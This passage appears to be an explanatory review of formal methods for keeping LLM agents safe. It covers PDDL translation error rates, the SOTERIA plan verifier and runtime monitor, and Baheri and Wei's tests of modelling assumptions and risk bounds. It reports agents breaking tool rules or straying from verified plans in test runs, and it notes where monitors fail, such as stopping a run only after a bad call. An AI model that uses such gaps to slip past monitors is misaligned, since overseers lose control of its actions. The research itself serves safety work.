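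Language models can help to write the formal descriptions, but they make many mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL had the correct meaning. If the translation is wrong, even a planner or verifier that works perfectly can give a wrong answer about the real system. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the requirements and useful. They also gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

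*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before the agent calls any tools. A language model writes the plan as a diagram of steps and tool calls, with conditions on the branches. The program verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. In one example, an airline requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, whether the passenger has already flown. A plan that checks only the age of the booking fails verification, and the language model has to repair it.

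During execution, a monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule. In tests with 207 tasks and four language models, no run broke a rule, while the best result for any other method on any benchmark was 93% of runs without a violation. The monitor was necessary for this result because a plan may fail verification and a language model may not follow its plan. With verified plans alone, only 80% of the airline runs were free of violations for one language model and 58% for another. The plans also helped, since a monitor that checks only the next call cannot ensure that a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, will happen.

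He and colleagues checked the formal rules by hand, but when they audited the results, they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones. The perfect score therefore applies to the corrected rules. The proofs also assume that each tool behaves as described. If a result contradicts the description, the monitor stops the run, but only after the call has happened.

Logs can reveal some of these mismatches. Baheri and Wei tested their first assumption by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous one once the current facts and the call were known. With all the facts in the file-system model, they found no such dependence in the 15 state-call pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact recording the user's confirmation, four of seven pairs failed the test. The test can show that a model omits something important, but passing it does not prove that the model is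 complete.

Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small violation of this assumption would raise the bound on risk. If the history can change the next-state probabilities by a total of η, the bound on the risk within T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For ten calls and η = 0.01, this maximum increase is 0.05, as much as the entire risk they allowed in the file-system test.
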